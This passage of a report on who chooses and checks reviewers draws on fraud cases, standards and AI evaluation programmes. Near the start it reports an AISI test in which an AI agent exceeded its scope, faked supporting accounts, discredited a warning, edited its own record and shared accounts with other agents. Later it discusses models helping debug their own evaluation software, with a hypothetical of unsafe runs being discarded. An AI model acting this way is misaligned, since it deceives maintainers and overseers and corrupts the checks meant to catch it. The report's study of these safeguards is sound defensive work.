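The reviewer was the project's maintainer, who decides which outside changes to accept. The AI agent couldn't replace the maintainer or approve its own change, but it could influence what the maintainer saw. It researched the people who ran the project, then created false identities and used them to press for approval. AISI's technical report, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, mentions a second account that posed as another human user and endorsed the change. When someone publicly questioned the change, the agent edited its earlier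 activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity.

The attempt failed because people looked at the code. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned the maintainer that the change would install malware. The AI agent then used a separate account to discredit the warning. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped every run within an hour.

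Separation of duties held here because only the maintainer's decision counted. The false identities could add pressure but not authority.

Nobody had assigned Demir, the student, to review the change, so the AI agent could not choose or avoid this reader. At the bank with the payments software, only the two assigned reviewers might ever see a change. The bank could let any employee read it and raise an objection, while still counting approvals only from the approver list. An AI agent might abuse this by inventing objectors to delay someone else's work, so the reviewers should test each objection against the code instead of counting the accounts on either side. The bank should also keep an uneditable copy of everything the maker submits, since a reviewer who arrives late might otherwise see only the cleaned-up version.

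AI agents can also reuse each other's accounts, which is a problem for anyone who relies on accounts to identify reviewers. AISI reports that one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used the accounts. A maintainer who had come to trust one of these accounts couldn't have known that a different agent now controlled it.

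It is hard to estimate from this case how often AI agents would behave this way in ordinary work. Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs included at least one unsanctioned action, but the runs weren't independent, because some AI agents built on what earlier ones had left. AISI had also misconfigured the instructions in some runs, so that the AI agent wrongly believed it couldn't solve the challenge without exceeding its scope. Some AI agents with correct instructions did the same, so the misconfiguration isn't the whole explanation. Nobody had told the AI agents not to deceive people online, and AISI can't yet say how far they understood that the people were real. The case does show that an AI agent can invent supporters for its own work without any instruction to deceive.

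AISI has since begun adding finer controls on internet access and monitoring that can block actions during a test. It is also checking that its tasks are solvable, auditing past tests for similar behaviour, and arranging an outside review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Willison was most surprised that the AI agents had run without any network restrictions. AISI says it already used fine-grained controls in all its other evaluations. AISI's changes should make it harder for an AI agent under test to reach a maintainer. They won't help a maintainer tell an invented supporter from a real one, and AISI acknowledges that in several cases the outcome depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

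### Researchers who reviewed their own papers

Unlike the false supporters the maintainer faced, false reviewers at several AI conferences had a vote. *Identity Theft in AI Conference Peer Review* (Shah, Bok and colleagues, 2025) describes 94 false profiles on OpenReview, a nonprofit platform that handles reviewing for most of the leading AI conferences. Shah, Bok and their colleagues all have roles at OpenReview.

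Some of these conferences receive tens of thousands of papers and have to assign a similar number of reviewers within a few days. Many therefore recruit through open online forms. The programme chairs, who run the reviewing, check whether each applicant is qualified. Dishonest researchers filled in the form with another researcher's name, employer and publications, but gave an email address that they themselves controlled. The chairs correctly judged from the publications that their author was qualified, but didn't establish that the applicant was that author.

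The email check had a similar gap. OpenReview sends a link to each new address, and clicking it proves only that the applicant can read mail sent there. All 94 false profiles passed. Of these, 92 used addresses at reputable universities, and two used the domains of institutions that no longer existed. A university domain made an address look like proof of the applicant's name, but many universities let members and visitors create extra addresses. A dishonest researcher could therefore obtain one that resembled somebody else's name, or ask an accomplice elsewhere to do so.

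Once inside the pool, the impostor tried to get their own paper assigned to them by bidding dishonestly or manipulating the text matching. If that worked, they reviewed the paper favourably under the stolen name. The false identity therefore also gave the maker influence over reviewer assignment. Some researchers created several profiles to improve their chances. Random assignment limits each profile's chance of getting the paper, but someone with three profiles, each with a 50% chance, would still get an average of 1.5 friendly reviews.

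OpenReview's staff found the 94 profiles in time-consuming investigations between February and April 2024 and again in April 2025. The count includes only profiles that staff detected at the conferences they examined, so the true number could be much higher. Shah and colleagues know of no similar investigation at any other platform, so the lack of reports from elsewhere isn't reassuring. They also warn that many conferences import reviewer lists from previous years, which could bring back an undetected impostor each time.

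Shah and colleagues propose many remedies, and OpenReview already uses several. The table below lists the main remedies and their drawbacks. Shah and colleagues identify some of the drawbacks, and others follow from how each check works.

| Remedy | Whom it might catch | Cost or remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Require an email address from an institution | Applicants with no link to the institution they name | Many legitimate reviewers have no such address or prefer not to use it, and 92 of the 94 false profiles had one |
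| Match the applicant's account or address with the one used for past papers | People who claim someone else's publications | Newcomers and people who have changed address need another route |
| Require a login through a researcher ID, such as ORCID, that is linked to past papers | People who claim someone else's publications | ORCID doesn't verify identities or prevent duplicates, and publishers would have to integrate it more closely |
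| Ask an established researcher to vouch for newcomers | Impostors without an accomplice | Vouching deters little unless the voucher also faces consequences, and it is harder for people with few contacts |
| Compare internet addresses and browser details, and search for duplicates | One person who runs several profiles | Colleagues on one network may look like one person |
| Have universities watch for addresses that imitate other people's names | Impostors who use an extra university address | It depends on the cooperation of a very large number of institutions |

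Matching an applicant with past papers looks the most promising, because it relies on a record that existed before an impostor applied. The impostor can create a new mailbox in minutes but can't easily get into the account that submitted a paper five years ago. This method can't verify people who have never published, so it would help least at the conferences that most need new reviewers.

The bank can verify its ten human reviewers more easily, because somebody can meet each of them before adding them to the approver list. Confirming their later approvals is harder. If an AI agent can read Priya's email, it can click any link the bank sends her, and the bank will record that she confirmed the approval. A physical security key that she keeps with her would provide the separate channel that Manji recommends.

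### Seventy-four alerts at Société Générale

In the next case, the reviewers were real and mostly independent of the person they checked. Jérôme Kerviel traded a type of option at Société Générale and had to keep the risk on his trades small. From 2005 he also made unauthorised bets on share prices and stock indexes. He hid them by entering fictitious trades that appeared to offset the bets, then cancelling each one before anyone had to confirm or settle it. *Mission Green* (2008), the bank's internal inspection report, lists 947 such trades.

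In January 2008, Kerviel bet €49 billion on rising indexes in less than three weeks. Société Générale discovered the position and lost €6.4 billion closing it. Kerviel had hidden a €1.5 billion profit from the year before, which reduced the overall loss to €4.9 billion.

His desk manager and that manager's superior were the first people responsible for checking him. The operations, accounting and risk departments then compared his trades with other records. The inspectors later found 74 alerts, which they defined as email exchanges in which a control department raised an anomaly in his trading. They linked 39 directly to the fraud and 25 indirectly, and established no link for the other 10.

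| Type of check | Alerts | Why the fraud stayed hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on market risk | 25 | Staff blamed recurring data problems, notified Kerviel and his managers, and made sure the figures returned to normal |
| Monthly comparison of trading and accounting results | 13 | Nobody tested his explanations, and managers didn't react when told |
| Trades with missing details | 10 | Staff neither tested his explanations nor told their superiors |
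| Large changes in account balances | 7 | Staff only confirmed that the balances matched internal data |
| Checks on newly entered trades | 6 | Staff neither tested his explanations nor told their superiors |
| Comparison of accounts between group companies | 5 | Accountants accepted an explanation from operations |
| Other checks | 8 | Staff closed seven, and the eighth exposed the fraud |

Kerviel could not appoint the people who checked him, but he could influence which of them noticed a problem. Different kinds of fictitious trade triggered different checks, and the inspectors believe he varied his methods partly to avoid facing the same people repeatedly. Each team saw only some of the anomalies, much as each pair of reviewers sees only part of a payments change that is split among several pairs.

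Kerviel's desk manager resigned in January 2007, and a successor did not start until April. In March, Kerviel also validated the results of his own main trading account. By the end of that month, his hidden position on index futures had reached about €5.5 billion.

### How explanations and forged messages closed the questions

The inspectors found only three cases in which control staff had failed to follow a procedure. The larger problem was that the procedures required staff to get conflicting records to agree, and Kerviel could make them agree by cancelling or changing the trade. Once the discrepancy disappeared, the question seemed settled. The accounting firm PwC (2008), which advised a committee of Société Générale's board, concluded that staff had confused clearing discrepancies with checking that the explanations were true.

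Kerviel supported his answers with forged emails on seven occasions, five in 2007 and two in January 2008. He forwarded them to the staff who had asked, as if people at outside firms had written to him confirming details of a trade. The inspectors found the forgeries partly by searching the email archive for the originals, which he had never received. In all seven cases, as when an AI agent writes "checked with Priya" in a note, the reviewer wanted confirmation from a third party but accepted it through the one under review.

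Most of the 74 alerts were closed without a forged message. A confident explanation was often enough, even when the listener didn't understand it. In January 2008, a support team member asked Kerviel about an extremely large exposure and later admitted not understanding his answer. The team closed the alert two days later, once Kerviel had cancelled the trades.

Kerviel's trading assistant also affected how credible the explanations seemed. The assistant belonged to the operations department and was responsible for the first checks on Kerviel's trades. When colleagues in operations asked about a discrepancy in July 2007, the assistant got an explanation from Kerviel and passed it on unchanged. They therefore heard the trader's own account from someone who was formally independent of the trading desk.

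The inspectors suspected that Kerviel's assistant may have colluded with him, because the assistant had entered almost 15% of the fictitious trades and had emailed him a figure close to his hidden profit. But a criminal investigation prevented them from questioning the assistant, and they left the matter to the courts. Even an honest person weakens a review by passing on an explanation without testing it.

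### Why the alerts didn't reach someone independent

Staff often had no instruction to report anomalies to anyone else. The inspectors write that staff didn't think to tell their superiors about even very large anomalies unless the procedure specifically required it. Accountants found differences of up to €1.1 billion between Société Générale's records and a subsidiary's. They asked operations for an explanation, as their procedure required, and took no further action.

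The departments also had no systematic way to bring their warnings together and send them to the right level, which PwC criticised. The team checking risk limits and the team looking for missing trade details could each see a recurring nuisance, but nobody had the job of asking why so many of the problems involved one trader.

Escalated alerts tended to reach Kerviel's own managers. In April and May 2007, Operations told managers at two levels that his explanations were inconsistent, and neither reacted. In October, the risk department emailed his desk about a breach of the desk's limit and copied two of his managers. Kerviel himself replied and confirmed the breach. His desk manager was new to trading and had little support, and the €43 million Kerviel declared for 2007 made up 59% of the desk's trading earnings.

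When the derivatives exchange Eurex questioned Société Générale in two letters in November 2007, the bank's compliance department relied on Kerviel's explanations for its reply. One letter mentioned the purchase of 6,000 contracts worth almost €1.2 billion within two hours. The department sent Kerviel's explanations to his desk manager to verify, but the manager didn't act on them. Eurex didn't respond to the department's offer of a conference call.

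The bank in the payments example could make the same mistake if it sends a disputed change to the manager who assigned the work to the AI agent. That manager knows the project but wants it finished, and may have to ask the AI agent what the reviewer's objection means. The dispute should go to someone outside the project who can check the code without relying on the AI agent's account. The bank should also record all disputes about an AI agent in one place, so that someone can notice patterns individual reviewers would miss.

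### The copy that Kerviel could not cancel

The last alert began much like the earlier ones. It concerned eight fictitious trades that Kerviel had entered in 2007, listing a Société Générale group company as the other party.

| Date in January 2008 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2–3 | At Kerviel's request, staff replaced the internal company with an outside broker in the records |
| 7 | The daily risk report showed a huge exposure to the broker, and staff suspected an error |
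| 8 | A support team asked Kerviel about it, and a copy of the data went to accountants who calculated how much capital the bank had to hold |
| 9–10 | Kerviel cancelled the trades, the exposure vanished from the risk report, and staff closed the alert |
| 15 | The accountants found the eight trades in their copy and asked about them |
| 16 | Operations replied that it had received confirmations, which were forged |
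| 17 | Kerviel told a meeting that the other party was really a different firm, and staff asked him for a signed contract or similar proof |
| 18 | He sent another forged confirmation, and staff from trading and operations met that evening |
| 19 | They contacted the second firm directly and learned that the trade was fictitious |

The accountants could keep asking about the trades because their copy dated from before the cancellation. The trades had raised the capital calculation by about €3 billion, and an assurance that they no longer existed didn't explain why they had been there. The answer finally came from a call with the firm itself, and a similar call in 2007 might have exposed one of the earlier forgeries.

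The meeting on 17 January also shows a risk in explaining an objection to the person under review. Kerviel learned that the broker was a problem because it had no agreement to provide security against losses. He then named a firm that would reduce the capital problem to about €390 million. An AI agent given detailed reasons for a refusal could likewise answer each one without fixing the fault. The reviewer should still give reasons, because honest makers need them. But after a serious refusal, the reviewer should check any new claim against a source the maker doesn't control.

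The bank could keep every withdrawn request for a payments change and send a sample to someone who hadn't handled them. If an AI agent withdrew a change as soon as a reviewer asked about duplicate transfers, the second reviewer could ask why the agent had proposed the change and whether the same code had appeared elsewhere.

### What Société Générale changed, and what hindsight hides

Before the fraud, nobody at Société Générale specifically checked cancelled or modified trades. The bank's *Report of the Board of Directors to the General Shareholders Meeting* (2008) lists such checks among its remedies, along with limits on the full size of positions, stronger confirmation of trades between group companies, and closer follow-up of alerts. The bank also announced a trading security body that would work across departments, with one team devoted to preventing fraud. The programme occupied nearly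 200 people and was expected to cost more than €100 million over two years, about 2% of the loss. The board published its plan only four months after the fraud was discovered, so the report can't show how well the changes worked.

The inspectors' figures make the fraud look easier to detect than it was, because the inspectors were searching past messages for mentions of a man they already knew to be guilty. The 74 alerts were spread over about 19 months and roughly a dozen kinds of check, and staff were also handling problems with other traders. Trading volumes had doubled in a year, and the operations team was understaffed.

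The inspectors also searched the rest of the investment bank for trades like Kerviel's and for other warning signs, such as fast-growing profits and few holidays. They then examined the 315 employees this search identified and found that none had used his methods. Kerviel's warning signs were therefore fairly common among people who weren't committing this fraud. A department that investigated every such sign would spend most of its time on innocent people, which helps to explain why staff accepted ordinary explanations. It doesn't excuse them for not making a phone call when the amounts reached hundreds of millions of euros.

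The inspectors worked for Société Générale and concluded that Kerviel's managers hadn't known about the fraud, but they couldn't question his former desk manager, who had left. Christian Noyer, governor of the Bank of France, judged the controls more harshly. He told a French Senate committee that none of them seemed to have worked properly and that staff hadn't followed up on those that did, according to Accountancy Age's *Bank of France governor slams SocGen's controls*. The inspectors found that staff mostly followed procedures, which is compatible with Noyer's account because the procedures themselves were inadequate.

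### How often frauds involve several people or an override

Société Générale's inspectors suspected two people but couldn't prove that more than one was involved. A survey of other frauds gives some idea of how common collusion is among cases that investigators solve. For *Occupational Fraud 2026*, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) asked its members to describe the largest fraud by an employee, manager or owner that they had investigated since January 2024. It received 2,402 usable cases from 143 countries and territories.

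| People involved | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 |

Almost half the cases involved at least two people, who together might defeat a rule that requires two. ACFE suggests that larger groups cause larger losses partly because they can bypass more controls. The difference could also arise because large frauds need more people, or because senior employees both handle more money and find accomplices more easily. The survey data can't distinguish between these explanations. Some accomplices were suppliers or customers, who might help with a fraud without approving anything.

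ACFE also asked investigators for the main weakness in each organisation's controls. They blamed a lack of controls in 33% of cases and an override of existing controls in 19%. The share for override was 19% or 20% for ordinary employees, managers and owners alike. If the investigators used the term consistently, people at every level can find ways around a rule, so the payments bank shouldn't assume that only administrators can override its reviews. The figures for collusion and override come from separate questions, so adding them could count some frauds twice.

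Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, almost three times as many as the next most common method exposed, and more than half the tips came from employees. This fits the open-source case, where someone with no formal role in the review raised a warning.

ACFE's method favours large, solved cases. Each investigator chose their largest case, the investigation had to be complete, and the investigator had to be reasonably sure who was responsible. This could exaggerate the losses and the share of frauds that involved several people. In the survey, 84% of culprits showed at least one behavioural warning sign, such as living beyond their means, but the survey didn't measure how many honest employees show the same signs.

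Most importantly, the survey leaves out frauds that separation of duties prevented. Suppose 1,000 employees attempt fraud, 950 alone and 50 with an accomplice. If separation of duties stops 900 of the lone attempts and none of the others, 50 of each kind succeed. A survey of the successful frauds would find collusion in half of them, close to ACFE's 49%, and might make separation of duties look weak even though it stopped 90% of attempts.

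## What laws, standards and AI companies' rules say about choosing reviewers

Lawmakers and standards bodies have written rules against many of these failures, usually after a scandal. Most of the rules require a review, but fewer specify who may choose, replace or vouch for the reviewer. Their drafters mostly had human managers in mind.

### Federal computer systems

NIST's Special Publication 800-53, the main American catalogue of security controls, binds federal agencies, except for their national security systems. Its control on separation of duties, AC-5, is in the standard set for systems of moderate or high impact. AC-5 requires an agency to identify the duties it wants to keep separate and to set permissions to match. But each agency decides which duties to list, so an agency that never considered reviewer assignment would still comply.

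Two further controls require dual authorisation. Under AC-3(2), two authorised people must approve a command before it runs, and CM-5(4) applies the same rule to changes to a system. In 2013, after Edward Snowden, a system administrator, copied secret files from the National Security Agency, its director promised a two-person rule for administrators. Neither control is in NIST's standard sets, so they bind only agencies that select them. In its guidance, NIST suggests rotating the duty among people to make collusion harder, but doesn't specify who picks them.

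The catalogue also fits poorly when an AI agent works through someone else's account. Control IA-2 requires agencies to identify each user uniquely and to link that identity to "processes acting on behalf of those users". An AI agent that approves a change as Priya is arguably one of her processes. If the bank had to follow IA-2, it could comply while logging the approval as hers.

### Who hires the auditor

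Under section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a listed company's audit committee must be "directly responsible for the appointment, compensation, and oversight" of the outside auditor. The committee's members must be directors who are independent of management. The committee also resolves disagreements between managers and the auditor about financial reporting, and it must give employees a confidential, anonymous way to complain about accounting. US stock exchanges must enforce these rules as a condition of listing.

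The best-known failure behind the Act was Enron, an energy company that in 2000 paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. An auditor with that much other work to lose has a reason to stay on good terms with management. In August 2001, Sherron Watkins, an Enron vice president, warned the chairman that the company might collapse in accounting scandals. She advised against having Enron's usual law firm, Vinson & Elkins, investigate, because it had worked on some of the deals in question, but Enron chose it anyway. The firm saw no need for a wider investigation, and by December Enron was bankrupt.

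The Act therefore deals with both assignment and escalation, but Enron shows the limits of its approach. The company already had an audit committee, chaired by a former dean of Stanford's business school, and the committee relied heavily on what managers and Andersen told it. Section 301 has an independent committee choose the auditor, but managers can still draw up the shortlist of audit firms. The bank would have the same problem if a risk officer outside the payments team chose the reviewers from a shortlist drafted by the AI agent. Choosing reviewers at random, as in Gujarat, would give the agent less opportunity to influence the choice.

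### Who carries the auditor's question

Auditors often write to a company's bank or customers to ask whether a balance in its books is real. If the reply passes through the company, the company can change it. AS 2310, the American audit standard on these confirmation requests, therefore makes the auditor responsible for selecting what to confirm, sending the requests and receiving the replies. The company's internal auditors may not do any of these steps for the auditor. The standard binds firms that audit US public companies, and the current version applies to financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025.

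Confirmation became routine after a fraud at McKesson & Robbins, a drug company that was found in 1938 to have invented about $19 million of stock and customer debts. Its auditors hadn't checked them with anyone outside the company. Auditors also need to control the post, as a later fraud showed. Russell Wasendorf, who ran the American futures broker Peregrine Financial Group, gave a post office box as the address of the firm's bank. When a confirmation request arrived there, he filled in a false balance and returned it as if the bank had replied. The fraud lasted nearly 20 years and was discovered in 2012, when a regulator moved to electronic confirmation. More than $200 million of customers' money was missing.

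Of these rules, AS 2310 offers the best model for checking an identity claim. If the bank's duty manager wants to know whether Priya approved a change, the manager should ask her directly, using contact details that the AI agent didn't supply and can't edit. Société Générale's staff would have exposed Kerviel's forged emails if they had checked with the supposed senders this way. Priya may have approved the change without reading it, but asking her directly at least establishes that the answer is hers.

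### Who approves an aircraft maker's own certifiers

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some employees of aircraft makers certify designs on its behalf because it lacks the staff to check everything itself. It once appointed these employees directly. Under a later scheme, the manufacturer selected, supervised and paid them.

Boeing developed the 737 MAX under that scheme. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. The House transportation committee's 2020 investigation cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of the responding employees with authority delegated by the FAA reported undue pressure from their employer. The survey doesn't prove that this pressure caused the crashes.

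Since January 2022, the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020 has required the FAA to approve each new certifier a manufacturer chooses before the certifier starts work. The Act also forbids supervisors at makers of large passenger aircraft from interfering with certifiers' work, and protects certifiers' direct contact with the FAA.

This law is binding, but it gives the FAA a veto over the manufacturer's nominees, and the manufacturer still pays the certifiers. A veto keeps out people who are plainly unqualified or conflicted, but it does less to stop a manufacturer from nominating only agreeable engineers from among those qualified, because the FAA never sees the names left out. The bank would have the same problem if the AI agent proposed reviewers and a coordinator could only reject them.

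### Two people for code and for face matches

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a voluntary framework from the Open Source Security Foundation. At the highest level of its rules for source code, at least two "trusted persons" must agree to every change to a protected branch before it is merged. A trusted person is a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes. The author can be one of the two, so only one other trusted person has to review the change. GitHub's settings can enforce the number of people who must agree.

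That last provision weakens the rule for code written by AI agents. If Priya submits an AI agent's change under her own name, she counts as one trusted person and Tom as the other, even if Priya has never read the code. SLSA lists one party controlling several accounts as a threat, but the organisation is responsible for preventing it. SLSA defines a "trusted robot" as automation whose identity and code no single person can influence. An AI agent that takes instructions from a single developer would probably not qualify.

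SLSA also leaves the organisation to decide who becomes a trusted person, and two-person agreement gives little protection if an attacker can become one of the two. In 2022, several accounts with little other history pressed the sole maintainer of xz, a widely used compression tool, to share control of the project. A contributor called Jia Tan gained maintainer rights and in 2024 released versions with a hidden backdoor.

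Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act requires two-person verification, but only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on street cameras against a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" have separately verified and confirmed it. The drafters were worried about the consequences of a wrong match. In Detroit in 2020, for example, police arrested Robert Williams after software wrongly matched an old licence photo to footage of a shoplifter.

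The article excuses police, border, migration and asylum authorities where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate, which covers many of the likely users. The requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU's package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, postpones it to 2 December 2027. The organisation that uses the system chooses the two people, and according to the Act's preamble, one of them may be the person operating it. The article doesn't cover an AI agent's change to payments code, but the equivalent at the bank would be counting the developer who directs the agent as one of the two reviewers.

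### Whether the reviewer is a person

SLSA and Article 14(5) both require humans, so someone must be able to tell a person from a program. NIST's Digital Identity Guidelines, revised in 2025, explain how to check who a person is and how that person should log in. They don't cover authentication between machines.

The draft by Booth and colleagues is meant to help fill this gap. It proposes a demonstration project built on existing standards, including OAuth, which lets a program act for a user with limited permissions, and SPIFFE, which gives each running program its own identity. But the draft leaves open how to tie an AI agent's actions to a person, and guides from NIST's cybersecurity centre are voluntary.

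Others also treat the matter as unfinished. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists identity standards for AI agents among the missing infrastructure that its controls rely on. The experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked AI security priorities by importance, placing permission frameworks for AI agents third and protocols for auditing AI companies seventh.

### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

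AI companies have begun to let outsiders examine their models and safety work from the inside. The company under review chooses its reviewer, and no law requires otherwise. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) refers to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it was giving a team from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to that of its own employees. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic compares them to the inspectors that regulators station inside large banks. The comparison makes the METR team sound more independent than it is, because a bank can't choose its regulator or remove the inspectors.

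OpenAI followed in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates model behaviour; and Goodfire, which analyses models' internal workings. Two of them have set out their terms in some detail, Apollo in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

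| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the assessor | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI, which must also approve each embedded staff member |
| Who publishes | METR, without an Anthropic veto | Apollo, in two reports | Transluce, but with no results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| What the company may redact | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
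| What the assessor may reveal about limits | Whether it thinks a redaction is justified | How redactions affect its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

OpenAI may screen Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are reasonable grounds, but they still let the company under review turn away a particular reviewer. Under terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo's staff can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose that. An employee who contradicts the company's account may therefore need documents to support the claim before Apollo can publish it.

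Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged in September to match Anthropic's employee-level access. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and praises the choice of assessors, but argues that the programme falls short of that pledge. Researchers interviewed for NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) made the same complaint. Transluce itself writes that its access isn't comparable to an employee's, though it plans a broader assessment in early 2027.

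### What redaction does to a review

The right to publish has already produced open disagreement, which a company that controlled its reviewer would usually prevent. In its August risk report, Anthropic assessed the risks from AI that automates research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

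For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not only the narrow categories in its October announcement. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still state its highest-level conclusions about risk and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. Redaction mattered less in an earlier exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise.

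A British parliamentary committee then tried to obtain the unredacted report. White (2026), replying for Anthropic on 4 December, declined to supply it, said the missing material could help other AI developers move faster, and accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, answered the same day that this was no reason to refuse to share the report with the committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December. Byrne's argument is stronger if the committee can keep the material secret, since Anthropic's stated worry is about competitors. Outsiders currently have to trust the account of the evidence given by METR, the reviewer Anthropic chose.

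A lot therefore depends on METR's independence. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially, and Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI. But access is also valuable to evaluators. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations, for not addressing an evaluator's fear of not being invited back. In Tirole's terms, the next invitation is a side payment that costs the company almost nothing. Bak-Coleman also criticises the standard's employment check for missing recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers. OpenAI's own protocols provide for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which could address some of these problems.

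A possible acquisition can create a larger conflict of interest than a job offer. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

Academic peer review is usually stricter. A paper by Gekker and colleagues recommends more AI security testing, and some of its authors work for a company that sells it. The research institute RAND used reviewers with no financial interest in organisations the recommendations could affect. It gave them the authors' disclosures and asked them to look for signs of bias. RAND also employs some of the authors, so the review wasn't fully external.

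### Models that work on their own tests

Internal and external assessors rely on software that runs the tests and counts the results, and the model under test may have helped to write it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, disclosed that staff under time pressure had used the model to debug the software that evaluates it and to analyse the results. The card acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such access to distort the measurements. The same month, OpenAI announced that early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex had helped to debug the model's training and diagnose its test results.

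Neither disclosure reports tampering, but ordinary mistakes could do similar damage. Suppose a model shows unsafe behaviour in eight of 100 test runs. The model is then asked to clean up the results, and it discards 20 runs as broken, including six of the unsafe ones. The reported rate of unsafe behaviour falls from 8% to 2.5%. Each deletion might look defensible, and an assessor who receives only the remaining 80 runs can't see that most of the unsafe runs were removed.

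In Clark and Wilson's terms, the scoring code is constrained data, and the model under test shouldn't be able to change it. Disclosure is useful but doesn't prevent such changes. Transluce has some protection because it may run some of its own tools and evaluations on OpenAI's models. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, METR can set its own priorities and run its own experiments within the training run it is examining. Both would be better able to notice a faulty test than an assessor who works only from the company's results.

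### Where a refused request goes

The bank can copy written rules for two of the AI agent's three channels, though none of these rules binds the bank. Sarbanes-Oxley and the aircraft law take the final choice of reviewer away from the managers under review. Under AS 2310, the person who needs a confirmation asks for it directly. The escalation path is covered least, because the rules for software and AI systems specify how many approvals are needed but contain little about refusals.

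SLSA requires two trusted persons to agree, and Article 14(5) requires two people to confirm. Neither text settles what happens if a third person has already said no, so an AI agent could conclude that it may keep asking. Suppose each of the bank's ten reviewers would independently approve a particular fault 10% of the time. The fault gets through 1% of the time if the agent gets two reviewers and must accept their answers, but 26% of the time if it can keep asking until two of the ten have approved. The final record would show two valid approvals in both cases.

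Sarbanes-Oxley comes closer because it sends disputes about the accounts to the audit committee, but it was designed for a few serious disagreements a year. A committee of directors can't hear disputes over hundreds of refused code changes a week. The law also doesn't help when nobody answers a request, because a timeout involves no disagreement or complaint.

OpenAI's pilot gives its reviewer, Transluce, a written route for disputes. Transluce can take a disagreement about access or redactions to its contact at the company, then to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also go straight to the committee, which receives the unredacted findings. This is better than sending every dispute back to the team under review, but the committee is less separate from the company than an outside regulator would be. According to *OpenAI Report Card*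 (2026), a campaign group's assessment, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board of the company it controls.
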